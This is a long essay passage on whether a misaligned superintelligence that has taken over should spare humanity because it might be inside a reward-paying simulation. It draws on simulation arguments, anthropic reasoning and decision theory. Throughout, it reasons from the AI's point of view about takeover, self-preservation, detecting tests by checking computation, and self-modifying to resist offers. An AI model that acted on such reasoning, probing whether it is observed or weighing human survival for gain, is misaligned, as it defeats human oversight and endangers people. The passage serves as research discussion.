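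Greene gives a similar warning about physics experiments that test whether our world is a simulation, because a positive result could make the simulation useless to the researchers running it. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues that we have nothing to worry about, and first points out that simulators could notice such a discovery only if they were monitoring us. Simulators who intend to reward an AI, however, would have to monitor it. The AI could probably think about simulators safely, since any realistic simulation of this period would contain people who do the same. Testing whether its world is real could be riskier, and under Matolcsi's terms an AI that did so would lose its reward.

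### What a short run would mean for a reward

If simulators always stop the run a week after an AI takes over, an AI that spares the humans in the hope of filling the simulated galaxy with paperclips will never get the chance. Any large reward would then have to come from outside the simulation, as Matolcsi's ten planets would. Turchin and colleagues imagine that a benevolent AI might merge with its creators at the end of the run and that a harmful one might be switched off or punished. Greene compares the hope that simulators will move us to a paradise after shutdown to "speculative theology", because we can't predict their morals. An AI that hopes for planets can't predict them either, though it may have read a few promises from humans who would like to give such rewards.

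If the simulators stop the simulation even earlier, when humans lose control, the AI never gets to decide whether to spare anyone. An AI that has already taken over and is still deciding whether to spare humans can conclude that it isn't in a simulation of this kind, however many exist. If Miller and Turchin are right about when their misaligned simulator stops, most of its simulations are irrelevant to the paperclip maker's decision.

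## How likely a new superintelligence should think it is that it is simulated

Even if the paperclip maker knew how many simulations run past the moment of takeover, it would have to turn that number into a credence that it is simulated, and philosophers disagree about how to do that. In the earlier example, it loses one planet by sparing the Earth if it is in base reality and gains ten if it is in a simulation, so it should spare the humans only if its credence in being simulated is above 1/11. Some methods give a credence far above 1/11, and others give one below it.

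### Starting from the ordinary picture

Carlsmith's *A Stranger Priority* (2022) distinguishes two types of simulation argument. Type 1 starts from our ordinary scientific picture of the world and concludes that we can't tell whether we are among the real people in it or the simulated ones. Carlsmith reads Bostrom's 2003 argument as Type 1.

Simulation arguments that rely on our ordinary picture of the world face a difficulty, because that picture also includes facts that would show whether we are simulated. Carlsmith imagines an office worker whose government announces that it will one day run a billion simulations of the present, but that many details will be lost by then, so nobody in the simulations will have the same books on their shelves as the worker does. A worker who believes the whole announcement can look at the bookshelf and conclude that this is the real world. To avoid that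 conclusion, the worker would have to trust what the government says about future computers but doubt what it says about the books.

An AI's equivalent of the bookshelf is the set of random numbers from which developers usually start training, and the paperclip maker could look up its own. Suppose it believes that a distant civilisation has solved alignment and simulates a billion takeovers by AIs it invented. Almost certainly, none of those AIs started from the paperclip maker's numbers. If this picture of the universe is right in every detail, the paperclip maker is real, however many simulations there are.

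Type 1 arguments also tend to undermine their own evidence. An AI that measures what computers can do learns about the physics of its own world. If that world is a simulation, the simulators' computers may work quite differently. Carlsmith thinks there may be answers to both objections, but prefers an argument that doesn't need them.

Another of Carlsmith's examples, however, involves exact copies. A scientist is about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with exactly the experiences the scientist is having now. Carlsmith would not feel comfortable assuming he was the original in that position. Nobody can yet copy a human's experiences, but anyone with an AI's files can run it on the same inputs as often as they like. Type 1 reasoning therefore gives the paperclip maker some reason to suspect that its own developers, who have its files, are testing it, but much less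 reason to suspect strangers who have never seen it.

### Comparing similar worlds

Carlsmith then imagines that the scientist's machine is slightly worse and can't reproduce the random speckles of light in the scientist's vision. It would be strange if this made the worry go away. Type 2 arguments explain why it shouldn't by comparing the prior probabilities of several possible worlds, meaning how likely each one was before the observer looked at any evidence.

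Suppose there is one real takeover and nine simulated ones, each by an AI that started from different random numbers, and that all ten worlds look real from inside. The paperclip maker's own numbers could belong to the real AI or to any of the nine simulated ones, which gives ten possible universes with the same structure. Its numbers were no more likely to turn up in the real world than in any one of the simulations, and everything it sees fits all ten possibilities equally well. If the universe has this structure, the paperclip maker should therefore assign a 10% probability to being the real AI.

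More generally, an observer can't give much credence to the combination of being real and living in a universe where nearly everyone in its apparent position is simulated. If there are 999,999 simulated AIs for each real one, the AI's credence in that combination can be at most one in a million. This holds whatever the AI believes about computing power, unless its other evidence strongly favours base reality.

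This reasoning may also apply to more cases than Bostrom's. Carlsmith imagines humans whose government will only ever simulate squid people. These humans have hands rather than tentacles, so they can see that they are not squid people. But a world where humans simulate squid people was no more likely in advance than one where some other animal simulates humans who expect to simulate squid people. Carlsmith's best guess is that the argument still works here, though he finds this counterintuitive. If he is right, the paperclip maker can't rule out being simulated just because every civilisation it can think of would rather simulate AIs that want staples.

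He is less sure about the case where the government plans to put a label in every simulated person's field of vision saying they are simulated. Someone who sees no label has better evidence of being real than someone who merely has no tentacles, but it is hard to say how much better.

Type 2 arguments rule out a combination of beliefs but don't establish a probability that the AI is simulated. Suppose the AI starts with a credence of 20% that most takeovers are simulated, and takes for granted that its own is real. It has to revise at least one of these beliefs, and Carlsmith describes several options. It could accept a credence of about 20% that it is simulated. It could decide that simulated takeovers must be very rare, which he thinks looks dogmatic, like assuming the scientist's button must be broken. Or it could become almost certain that it is simulated.

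### Thomas's argument

Thomas argues that we should be nearly certain we are simulated. Bostrom's argument that we are probably simulated relies on evidence that simulated people greatly outnumber real ones, and it is hard to see how people inside a simulation could have such evidence. Thomas asks instead what we should expect if we are *not* simulated. In that case our evidence about computers is sound, and there is at least a small chance that our descendants will run a vast number of simulations. That chance is enough to produce a high expected ratio of simulated to real people, meaning the average ratio across all possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is.

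In Thomas's example, a person who assumes that they are real assigns a 90% chance to there being no simulations and a 10% chance to there being 100 simulated people for each real one. The expected ratio of simulated to real people is 10. The person's credence in being real then divides into 90 units for a world without simulations and 10 units for a world with them. In a world with simulations, a person is 100 times as likely to be simulated as real, so being simulated gets 1,000 units. The odds of being simulated are therefore 1,000 to 100, which is a credence of about 91%.

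Carlsmith accepts the arithmetic but rejects the starting point. The 90–10 split comes from people who had never considered that they might be simulated. Once they consider it, they can keep the 90 units where they are and redistribute only the 10, putting about 9.9 on being simulated and 0.1 on being real in a world full of simulations. Their credence in being simulated is then about 10%.

Carlsmith shows how little Thomas's method needs to reach a strong conclusion by describing a world where simulations look impossibly expensive, everyone considers them an abomination and an asteroid is about to hit. Forecasters who assume that they are real still give a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will survive and run a billion billion simulations. The expected ratio of simulations to real worlds is then a billion to one, so people who keep those odds must be almost certain that they are simulated.

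Thomas's premise is harder to satisfy for the paperclip maker than for us. If its takeover is real, the humans it defeated probably won't run any simulations. A high expected ratio has to come from other civilisations, or from AIs that simulate takeovers for their own reasons.

### One civilisation or many

In the earlier worked example, each civilisation has a chance $p$ = 0.1 of solving alignment, and each one that succeeds runs $N$ = 1,000 simulated takeovers. Out of 1,000 civilisations, about 100 succeed and run a total of 100,000 simulated takeovers, while the other 900 have real ones. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be in any of these takeovers would have a credence of about 0.991 that it is simulated.

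Now suppose there is only one civilisation. Either it solves alignment, and the universe contains 1,000 simulated takeovers and no real one, or it fails, and there is one real takeover and no simulations. The AI's credence that it is simulated depends on its rule for self-locating uncertainty, or uncertainty about which of several observers with the same evidence it is.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer reasons as if it had been picked at random from the observers in its world. Suppose the AI counts only AIs that have just taken over as observers. Both possible universes contain at least one, so the AI learns nothing about which universe it is in from finding itself in this position, and its credence in being simulated stays at 0.1.

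The self-indication assumption (SIA) also favours worlds that contain more observers like oneself, in proportion to their number. The successful universe has 1,000 times as many AIs in this position, so it gets 1,000 times the weight:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1{,}000}{0.1 \times 1{,}000 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.991$$

The difference is worth almost ten planets to the AI:

| What the AI assumes | Credence in being simulated | Expected gain from sparing the Earth |
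|---|---|---|
| One civilisation, SSA | 0.1 | 0.1 planets |
| One civilisation, SIA | 0.991 | 9.9 planets |
| 1,000 civilisations, either rule | 0.991 | 9.9 planets |

In the first row, the number of simulations makes no difference. The AI's credence would stay at 0.1 even if a civilisation ran a million tests instead of a thousand. If the chance of solving alignment were 0.05, no number of tests would persuade the AI to spare anyone. More tests by successful civilisations can make up for a low success rate only if the AI accepts SIA or thinks there are many civilisations.

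The AI probably won't know how many civilisations there are. Suppose that, before considering which AI it is, it thinks there is a 10% chance of 1,000 civilisations and a 90% chance of one. Under SSA, its credence in being simulated is then 0.1 × 0.991 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.19. But if 10% is its credence in 1,000 civilisations *assuming it is real*, Thomas's method gives an expected ratio of about 11 simulated AIs for each real one, and a credence in being simulated of at least 0.92. This is the same dispute as before between Thomas and Carlsmith. An AI that started from the first view and then learned that it was real would lower its 10% to about 0.1%, because real AIs are such a small share of all AIs in the universe with many civilisations.

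Quantum mechanics could make one civilisation behave like many. In Bostrom's coin-toss example, the credence in being simulated rises from just under 50% to 99.8% if both outcomes happen in different branches of reality. If solving alignment also depends on quantum events, and humans succeed in branches with a tenth of the total weight, then real and simulated takeovers both exist, and the AI's credence is 99.1% even without SIA.

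The figure of 0.1 planets includes only the reward one AI expects for itself. If the AI also counted what its simulated counterparts would earn by making the same choice, the expected total would be 0.1 × 1,000 × 10 = 1,000 planets, against an expected loss of 0.9 planets. Whether it should count those rewards depends on its decision theory.

### Which rule should it use?

SSA's answer depends on the AI's reference class, the set of observers it compares itself with. Suppose this includes all AIs, and that the successful civilisation would have a million of them, counting the 1,000 in simulated takeovers. If the failed world will also eventually have a million AIs, SSA gives a credence of 0.991 that the AI is simulated, the same as SIA. If the failed world will only ever have 100, a larger share of its AIs are at the moment of takeover than in the successful civilisation, and the credence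 falls to 0.011. Strangely, the AI could then become more confident that it was real by planning to build fewer successors. Carlsmith finds the choice of reference class worryingly arbitrary.

SIA avoids that choice but can make an observer extremely confident on almost no evidence. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that some civilisation runs a trillion simulated takeovers, and otherwise expects only one takeover, a real one. SIA multiplies that chance by a trillion, so the AI becomes almost certain that the simulations exist. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem, after a thought experiment in which someone claims to settle a question in cosmology just by counting the observers each theory predicts. Carlsmith still prefers SIA and argues that we should consider accepting this consequence.

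An AI that rejects SIA could still reach a high credence that it is simulated from astronomical evidence. Bostrom notes that if space is flat or open, is much the same everywhere and has no unusual shape, it is infinite and contains infinitely many civilisations. But both simulated and real takeovers might then be infinite in number, and it is unclear what fraction of an infinite population is simulated. Bostrom suggests, among other options, measuring the fraction inside larger and larger spheres and seeing where it settles, though Carlsmith says this approach has serious problems.

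### A rare moment

The very unusual position of an AI in the middle of a takeover may itself suggest a simulation. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* applies SSA to people who might influence a superintelligence. If AIs run many simulations to learn what other AIs are like, a large share of simulated minds will be close to the creation of an AI, so people in that position should become more confident that they are simulated. The new AI is even closer to the events such simulators want to study.

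How much simulators' extra interest in takeovers matters depends on whether they also simulate ordinary moments. Suppose the paperclip maker and an AI that schedules trains each have a credence of 0.4 that somebody simulates their era. Suppose also that such simulations would contain 1,000 schedulers for each real one and a million takeovers for each real one. The scheduler's credence in being simulated should then be 0.3996, and the paperclip maker's just under 0.4. The extra interest in takeovers hardly matters here, because a ratio of 1,000 to one already brings the credence close to 0.4. But if nobody simulates train schedulers, the scheduler can be sure that it is real, while the paperclip maker's credence stays near 0.4.

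*Will an AGI ASI adopt the doomsday argument* points out that if the number of AIs keeps growing exponentially, an AI that considers its place in the sequence may also find that it is exceptionally early. Under SSA, the chance of being in the first 1% of all observers is 1%. The doomsday argument uses this reasoning to predict that humanity won't last long enough to produce vastly more people than have already lived.

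A paperclip maker that plans to build a trillion successors could draw the same conclusion and expect its plan to fail. But it could also conclude that its world is a simulation of an early period, run long afterwards. It can't tell from its position in the sequence which explanation is right.

### Signs that the world is real

Some AI researchers have proposed training an AI in a small simulation, releasing it into a larger one, and repeating this until it can no longer be sure when it has reached the real world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* that a superintelligence would know. They give several signs it could look for:

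- The laws of physics are simple and seem to describe a complete world, unlike those of a video game with an AI added to it.
- The world explains where the AI came from. It contains evolved primates who could plausibly have built it, and the AI runs on the same physics as everything else.
- The world contains far more computing power than it takes to run the AI.
- Complex systems react to what the AI does. If it makes a brilliant trade on the stock market, people might make a billion trades in response over the next day, each reflecting human intelligence. Faking a billion stupid trades is easy, but faking these would be very hard.

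These signs are strong evidence against a simulation run by the AI's own developers. A company that uses most of its computers to train and run an AI has far too little computing power to simulate a planet of human minds around it. The company could invent a history for the AI, but a superintelligence could check millions of documents at once for inconsistencies.

They are much weaker evidence against simulators with vastly better technology. Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument against those simulators is their separate claim that such beings would have no reason to care about humans.

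| Sign | Could today's developers fake it? | Could far more advanced simulators? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, consistent physics | Not under close inspection | Yes, by running the laws in full or filling in whatever the AI examines |
| An explanation of the AI's origin | Only a shallow one | Yes, since a simulation of AI's creation would include it |
| Vast computing power | No | Yes, but it could be very expensive |
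| Human reactions to the AI's moves | Not on a large scale | Yes, if they simulate the people in detail |

A new superintelligence's apparent history of being built by humans is almost no evidence about whether it is simulated, because simulators who want to know how an AI treats its creators have to give it creators and a history in which they built it. They may not have to run that history, though. Bostrom mentions that a simulation might have started quite recently and might not include every mind that appears to be in it. An AI's simulators could load its memories of training from a file and start the simulation just before the takeover.

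The main remaining evidence about whether the AI is simulated is how much computation its world lets it use. The AI could work on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring certain enormous numbers. If it got the right answers, somebody's computers must have done the work. Few simulators would want to provide unlimited computation for this, so a world that let the AI keep going would be more likely to be real. Under Matolcsi's terms, though, an AI that ran this test would forfeit the reward.

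Even this sign fails if the simulators can alter what the AI thinks. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that they could edit the brain of anyone who noticed an error. An AI is already software, so editing it might be even easier, and the simulators could make it believe it had checked an answer when it hadn't. But simulators running an experiment on the AI's choices might only hide errors in its simulated surroundings and leave its reasoning about the humans alone.

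Thomas discusses a subtler sign, which is that our universe appears to be more than ten billion years old and almost entirely lifeless. Simulators could save effort by simulating a small inhabited region and faking the rest. If an AI's evidence consists only of how things appear, it has the same evidence whether the distant galaxies are real or faked. But some philosophers think that our evidence is whatever we know. On that view, an AI in base reality might know that the galaxies exist, and so have evidence that a simulated AI lacks. Thomas tentatively replies that if the appearances themselves make it likely that the AI is simulated, it may not be in a position to know that the galaxies exist.

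The AI also has to weigh any evidence that it is or isn't simulated against its starting odds. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who starts with odds of a billion to one in favour of being simulated, and whose experiences are a million times as likely in base reality as in a simulation. The odds are still a thousand to one in favour of a simulation. At a credence of 0.991, the paperclip maker's odds are about 111 to one, and it would stop sparing the humans only if it saw evidence more than 1,100 times as likely in base reality as in a simulation. At a credence of 0.1, evidence 1.2 times as likely would be enough.

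### Young and mature AIs

A superintelligence that has spent a million years spreading through its galaxy will have better evidence about whether it is simulated than one that has just taken over its planet. Suppose that simulators continue only 10 of the 100,000 simulated takeovers until the AI has filled its galaxy, because continuing the rest would take too much computation. All 900 real AIs also reach that stage. An AI that gets there should lower its credence in being simulated from 0.991 to 10/910, or about 0.011, which is too low for the prospect of a reward to justify continuing to spare the humans.

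A mature AI might also run simulations of its own, and Thomas argues that this need not convince it that it is simulated. Suppose a real world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs another 100, and the process stops there. Of the 10,101 worlds, only 101 contain simulations. An observer who knows nothing about which world it is in has a one in 10,101 chance of being in the real one. Once it discovers simulations in its own world, that chance rises to one in 101.

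Other discoveries could make a mature AI think it more likely that it is simulated. It might meet aliens, which would make it more likely that many civilisations have faced the same problem, or it might find a good argument for the self-indication assumption (SIA). If it learned that it could run convincing worlds with very few resources, it would have less reason to think that resources limit other simulators.

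Bostrom compares early ignorance to a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose without knowing their own position. A moral being might prefer us to choose while we are still ignorant, because self-interest is then closer to what morality requires. Matolcsi's rule that an AI must bind itself early uses the same ignorance.

A young AI should not be confident that its world is real just because it expects its older self to be. In the example, only 910 of the 100,900 young AIs ever fill a galaxy. Nearly all of those 910 are real, but nearly all of the young AIs are simulated and will never see the evidence that would have convinced them their world was real.

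## Whether the chance of being simulated should change what the AI does

Even if the paperclip maker thinks it is very likely being simulated, what it should do also depends on what it would gain or lose if it is simulated and if it isn't. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), by the philosopher Adam Elga, works through a similar choice for a human villain.

### Elga's Dr Evil

Dr Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone, sends him a letter saying that it has put a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr Evil, including reading the letter. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

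Elga separates what Dr Evil should believe from how he should act on it, and most of the paper is about belief. Elga defends an indifference principle, under which someone who is sure that several people in the world are in states that feel exactly like their own should give equal credence to being each of them. Dr Evil's credence that he is Dup should therefore be one half. The principle applies only to positions within a single possible world, so it doesn't imply that we should give a credence of one half to being brains in vats, which Elga says would be absurd.

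His argument involves a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. The next morning Al and the duplicate wake up feeling exactly alike. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think when he wakes:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. If he found out that he was Al, it should still be 10%, because the researchers would have duplicated him either way.
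3. If he found out that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should again be 10%.

The second and third claims compare the same heads case with two different tails cases. Heads can be 10% likely in both comparisons only if the two tails cases are equally likely. Al's credences must then be 45% for each tails case and 5% for each heads case, so he should think he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

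Elga supports the third claim with a variation in which only Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up has exactly the information that the third claim describes. Someone with Al's memories will wake up however the coin lands, so waking up is no evidence about the coin.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) reply that this reasoning is circular, because the third claim is justified only if we already accept the indifference principle. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that such principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk, by supplying exact odds, as if for a lottery, when we may have no basis for any odds at all. Dr Evil may not need exact odds, since even a small chance of torture could be reason enough to surrender. But at ten planets for one, the paperclip maker has to know whether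 its credence in being simulated is above 1/11. If it can only place that credence somewhere between 1% and 99%, it can't calculate what to do.

Elga concludes that Dr Evil should surrender, but he doesn't like the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all with his experiences, and arranging for each to be tortured if it ever surrendered. When he read the letter, he would then think he was probably one of those brains, and would refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil with millions.

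The paperclip maker also can't tell whether it has real power or is being tested. But it hasn't received a truthful letter about the tests, so it must estimate how likely they are to exist. Its simulated counterparts also probably aren't exact copies of it, so Elga's principle doesn't strictly apply to them.

Dr Evil and the paperclip maker also want different things. Dr Evil wants to avoid being tortured himself, so it matters a great deal to him whether he is the original or the duplicate. The paperclip maker wants more paperclips to exist and doesn't care which AI makes them, so a brain race would be pointless for an AI like this.

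### What the AI controls in each case

One commenter on a proposal of this kind argued that a paperclip-making AI should act as if it were in base reality even if it probably isn't, because it has far more influence there. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 99.9% chance that it is in a simulation, where it will be switched off next week whatever it does. If it is simulated, nothing it does can produce a real paperclip, so only the remaining 0.1% chance affects its decision, and it takes the humans' metal.

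Matolcsi reasons this way about his own life in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, a post about how imagined simulators could manipulate an AI. He suspects that simulators are especially interested in people thinking about simulations, and that they run many short simulations of just those moments. While writing the post, he therefore thought he was probably in one that would end when he finished, perhaps after a thank-you message appeared in the sky. But he wouldn't bet $100 on seeing the message. Money is useful to him only if he isn't about to be switched off, so he makes his bets largely as if his world were real.

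This is a strong objection to any test that offers the AI nothing outside the simulation. It is much weaker against Matolcsi's own scheme, which rewards the AI with real planets. The decision then depends on how much the AI's choice changes in each case, which is one planet lost if its world is real and ten gained if it is simulated.

The objection would succeed if the simulators asked for more than they gave in return. Soares gives an example in which humans who have already lost ask the AI for half the universe. They promise to use their half to run many copies of the AI and reward it with 1% of the universe for its generosity. The AI gets a whole universe of paperclips if it refuses and 51% of one if it agrees. Running more copies might make the AI nearly certain that it is one of them, but it would still get more paperclips by refusing. Matolcsi agrees, and the rewards in his proposal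 come from civilisations that succeeded, not from what the AI hands over.

### Why only the total payment matters

As before, let $p$ be each civilisation's chance of solving alignment and $N$ the number of tests that each successful one runs. Each test pays $r$ planets to an AI that spares its creators, and sparing the Earth costs a real AI $c$ planets. If all the AIs follow the same policy, a policy of sparing the Earth gains them $pNr$ planets per civilisation on average and costs them $(1-p)c$. It pays if

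$$pNr > (1-p)c$$

An AI that thinks only about its own reward can reach the same condition. If it counts all the AIs in its position equally, its credence in being simulated is $q = pN/(pN + 1 - p)$, and it should spare the Earth if $qr > (1-q)c$. Substituting for $q$ and multiplying out gives the inequality above.

The number of tests and the reward for each appear only as a product, $Nr$, which is the total reward a successful civilisation gives out. With $p = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, that total must exceed nine planets, however many tests the civilisation runs.

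| Tests per successful civilisation | Reward in each | AI's credence that it is simulated | Average net gain per civilisation from sparing the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 planets | 0.1 | 999.1 planets |
| 1,000 | 10 planets | 0.991 | 999.1 planets |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 planets | 0.99999 | 999.1 planets |
| 1,000,000 | Nothing | 0.99999 | −0.9 planets |

In the last row, the AI is almost certain that it is simulated and still has no reason to spare anyone. Soares made this point in reply to Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He argued that the number of simulations makes no difference to what an AI does if it cares about the outside world.

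Matolcsi largely accepts this. He agrees that for some AIs, one accurate prediction with a reward of ten million planets would work as well as a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each. He would still run the million simulations, because the first AI to take over might reason more like a human and be more impressed by the thought that it is probably simulated. Running them would take few resources compared with the planets given away. One of his readers preferred predictions made without running the AI, because the simulators could then avoid creating minds that might suffer.

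### AIs with other goals

The comparison changes for an AI that mainly wants to survive. Under Matolcsi's terms, such an AI has a 50% chance of surviving a test if it binds itself never to harm the humans and at most a 25% chance if it refuses. Suppose that sparing them in base reality lowers its chance of survival by one percentage point, because they might build a rival. It should then spare them if

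$$q \times 0.25 > (1-q) \times 0.01$$

which is true when its credence in being simulated is above about 4%.

The number of tests can determine what this AI does. If one civilisation in a thousand solves alignment and each of these runs a single test, the AI's credence in being simulated is 0.1%, and even guaranteed survival wouldn't be a large enough reward. If each runs 1,000 tests, the credence is about 50% and the original terms are enough. Simulators can't replace many tests with one enormous reward, because nothing they offer this AI is worth more to it than certain survival. Because the number of tests matters, Elga's brain race becomes possible again, and victorious AIs' counter-simulations would offset the humans' tests.

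An AI with satiable values may also be easier to persuade to spare humans. Suppose it wants to make a million paperclips of its own. In base reality it can do this with or without the humans' metal, so it gives up almost nothing by sparing them. In a test it gets to finish only if it spares them. Even a very small credence that it is being simulated could then be enough to persuade it. But if it only wants a million paperclips to exist *somewhere*, and it believes that another AI has already made them, simulators can't offer it anything it wants.

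The commenter who raised the objection about influence suggested that a deal would also be possible with an AI that preferred a few paperclips in every universe to a huge number in one. Such an AI would gain little from the Earth's metal in a universe it already controlled, but a great deal from the first planet of paperclips in a universe that humans controlled. According to *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, most updateless agents with bounded goals would gain by being kind to the weak. One of its examples is an AI that wants to raise the average density of paperclips across all universes, though that AI would gain only if the rewards added more paperclips than it gave up by being kind.

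A reader of one such proposal noticed that if an AI values paperclips less the more it doubts they are real, it might prefer to deceive itself into believing they are.

### What the decision theories recommend

A paperclip maker that follows causal decision theory counts only the reward it can cause itself to receive. If there is one civilisation and the AI uses SSA, that reward is the expected gain of 0.1 planets calculated earlier.

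An evidential decision theorist also treats its choice as evidence of what similar AIs choose. If the AIs in all thousand tests are similar enough to reach the same decision, it can count all their rewards, and its expected gain is 999.1 planets.

If the AI also accepts SIA in the case of a single civilisation, it counts the simulations twice, once when it sets its credence and again when it adds up the rewards. It might then choose a policy that loses on average. Suppose each of the thousand tests rewards it with a thousandth of a planet, for one planet in total. Sparing the Earth has a 10% chance of gaining one planet and a 90% chance of losing one, which is an average loss of 0.8 planets. But the AI's credence in being simulated is 0.991, so it expects to gain about 0.98 planets.

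Nelson saw another problem with evidential reasoning. He wrote about Elga's paper in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), and his list of weak points that month included an AI that decides to create many simulated copies of itself. Such a plan could resemble Dr Evil's defence. An AI that intends to simulate its own youth a billion times, and let every copy do as it likes, has evidence that it is one of those copies and not in a human test. A causal reasoner would object that making the plan can't change which world the AI is already in.

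An updateless AI judges whole policies, so it can use the condition $pNr > (1-p)c$ directly, without first settling its credence. It might still not spare the humans once it knows that its world is real. If the simulators reward every AI that spares its creators while unsure, the best policy is to spare them when unsure and take the metal when certain that the world is real. AIs in the tests would earn the same rewards as if they always spared the humans, and real AIs that discovered the truth in time would lose nothing. An updateless AI that is certain its world is real would spare the humans only if simulators withhold rewards from AIs that they predict would do otherwise. Matolcsi's scheme doesn't depend on simulators doing this, because it requires the AI to bind itself before it can find out whether its world is real.

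If only one civilisation ever existed, an AI that knows it is in base reality also knows that the humans failed and that nobody will ever run the tests. If it spared them even then, it would give up a planet for rewards in a world that never came to exist. Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting on Matolcsi's post, rejects updateless reasoning for a similar reason. He cares only about the real world and sees no independent argument for acting as if he cared about other worlds. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, replied that he no longer fully endorses it, although he knows of no specific alternative he thinks is better. The objection has much less force if there are many civilisations, because some that provide the rewards would then actually exist.

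### Why an AI might ignore threats

An AI that follows the best overall policy may refuse to give in to threats, even when giving in would be better for it on a particular occasion, because being known to give in attracts more threats. Similarly, if a shopkeeper is known never to pay protection money, even after a gang has burned down the shop, gangs have no reason to make threats unless they simply want to burn shops.

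Soares argues against a plan to frighten an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. Under the plan, humans who survive in some other future would run many copies of the AI and give a low signal to every copy that betrayed its creators. He supposes that if the AI gives in to this threat, its copies get an average signal of 0.5. If it is known never to give in, the humans have no reason to create the copies, and the one real AI gets a signal of 1.

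The humans might insist that they would carry out the threat anyway. Soares replies that they would have to do so knowing it had no effect. Anyone who defends the threat by saying it might work admits that they wouldn't bother if it couldn't. He calls the AI's refusal his "pretty-strong guess", not a theorem, because it depends on whom else the AI expects to meet. If almost everyone who made threats carried them out regardless, refusing could be the worse policy.

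This lets Dr Evil accept Elga's indifference principle without surrendering. If the Philosophy Defense Force could predict that he would never give in to threats, it would gain nothing by building Dup. But if it built Dup without considering how Dr Evil would respond, refusing achieves nothing and he risks being tortured. Under causal decision theory, the Force's reasons for building Dup don't matter, because Dup already exists and Dr Evil may be Dup.

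### When a reward counts as a threat

Matolcsi is trying to make an offer. Someone who refuses an offer is no worse off than if nobody had made it, whereas someone who refuses a threat is worse off. To apply this distinction to a simulated AI, we have to decide what would have happened if nobody had made the proposal, and there are several possible baselines.

Matolcsi compares the AI's situation with never having existed. His terms are an offer by this standard, because he wants even an AI that refuses them to be better off for having been created.

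The terms look different if the alternative is that the simulators don't interfere. Under the terms, the simulators stop an AI that harms the humans, so it loses the simulated universe it was about to conquer. The paperclip maker has no reason to mind, because it doesn't value simulated metal. But an AI that enjoyed ruling its simulated world could reasonably regard the terms as a threat.

Soares uses another baseline for an AI that cares about its experiences averaged over all its copies. Suppose one real AI would have a life worth 1, and humans in another world run 1,000 copies of it. Each copy gets a life worth 0.5 if it cooperates and 0.25 if it refuses. The AI gives up so little by cooperating in base reality that the loss can be ignored.

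| | Average life per copy | Total over all copies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs copies | 1 | 1 |
| The copies cooperate | 0.50 | 501 |
| The copies refuse | 0.25 | 251 |

If the AI cares about the average, it would have preferred the humans never to run the copies, so their terms are a threat, and it might refuse to cooperate in order to discourage the humans from running them. If it cares about the total, the same terms are an offer, because it gains from the copies even when they refuse, and the copies gain still more by cooperating.

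The paperclip maker with linear values is the clearest case. It gets extra planets only if somebody runs the tests and it accepts the deal. Being known as an AI that accepts such deals therefore doesn't harm it, and it would welcome more of them.

The objection applies more strongly to *Alignment by default*, because its argument relies mostly on what simulators could take away from the AI. An AI that ignores threats might ignore this one but still accept an offer of ten planets in exchange for one.

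### An AI that makes itself ignore offers

In 2010 a critic argued that a rogue AI could defeat Nelson's plan by modifying itself, before it looked at the outside world, so that it couldn't understand threats of this kind. Humans who later simulated it would find that it had already done so, and threatening it would be useless.

Nelson agreed that deterrence would fail if all AIs modify themselves to ignore threats from every agent, including agents they consider irrational, and if every simulation meant to deter an AI counts as a threat. He asked why the critic believed either claim, and whether the critic had a concrete definition of a threat. If some AIs don't modify themselves in this way, the plan could still work on them.

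His second condition is especially doubtful for simulations that offer a reward. In the earlier example, sparing the Earth gains the AIs 999.1 planets per civilisation on average. An AI that made itself unable to understand the offer would give up that gain, so it would do better to ignore threats but still listen to offers. Another reader described a later version of Nelson's plan as cooperation between rogue and friendly AIs that simulate one another. In that version, neither side gains by moving first.

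The critic's AI also has to modify itself before it learns much about the world. That is hard to arrange for an AI trained on human writing, which may have read about such deals long before it can rewrite itself.

An AI could still have a basic goal of never letting anyone manipulate it with rewards or punishments, even when giving in would serve its other goals. Nelson included this possibility in his 2007 list. Such an AI would refuse an offer of ten planets as readily as it would defy a threat. Nelson considered several of the other failures on his list irrational, because those AIs would do better on average by accepting that they might be simulated. He didn't say this about an AI that wants to resist manipulation, which would achieve that goal by refusing.

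### How imagined simulators could steer an AI

An AI that changes its conduct to please possible simulators could also turn against humans if it thought the simulators wanted that. Matolcsi describes how this could happen in the post about the Solomonoff prior, a mathematical rule that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued that beings in other universes could manipulate a predictor that used this rule. Matolcsi thinks the danger is more general and doesn't depend on the rule.

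In his story, humanity has a superintelligent Oracle that always tries to give accurate predictions. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve, ten years later, of their decision if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. The aliens' demands are unjust, and by any ordinary calculation the humans would win the war.

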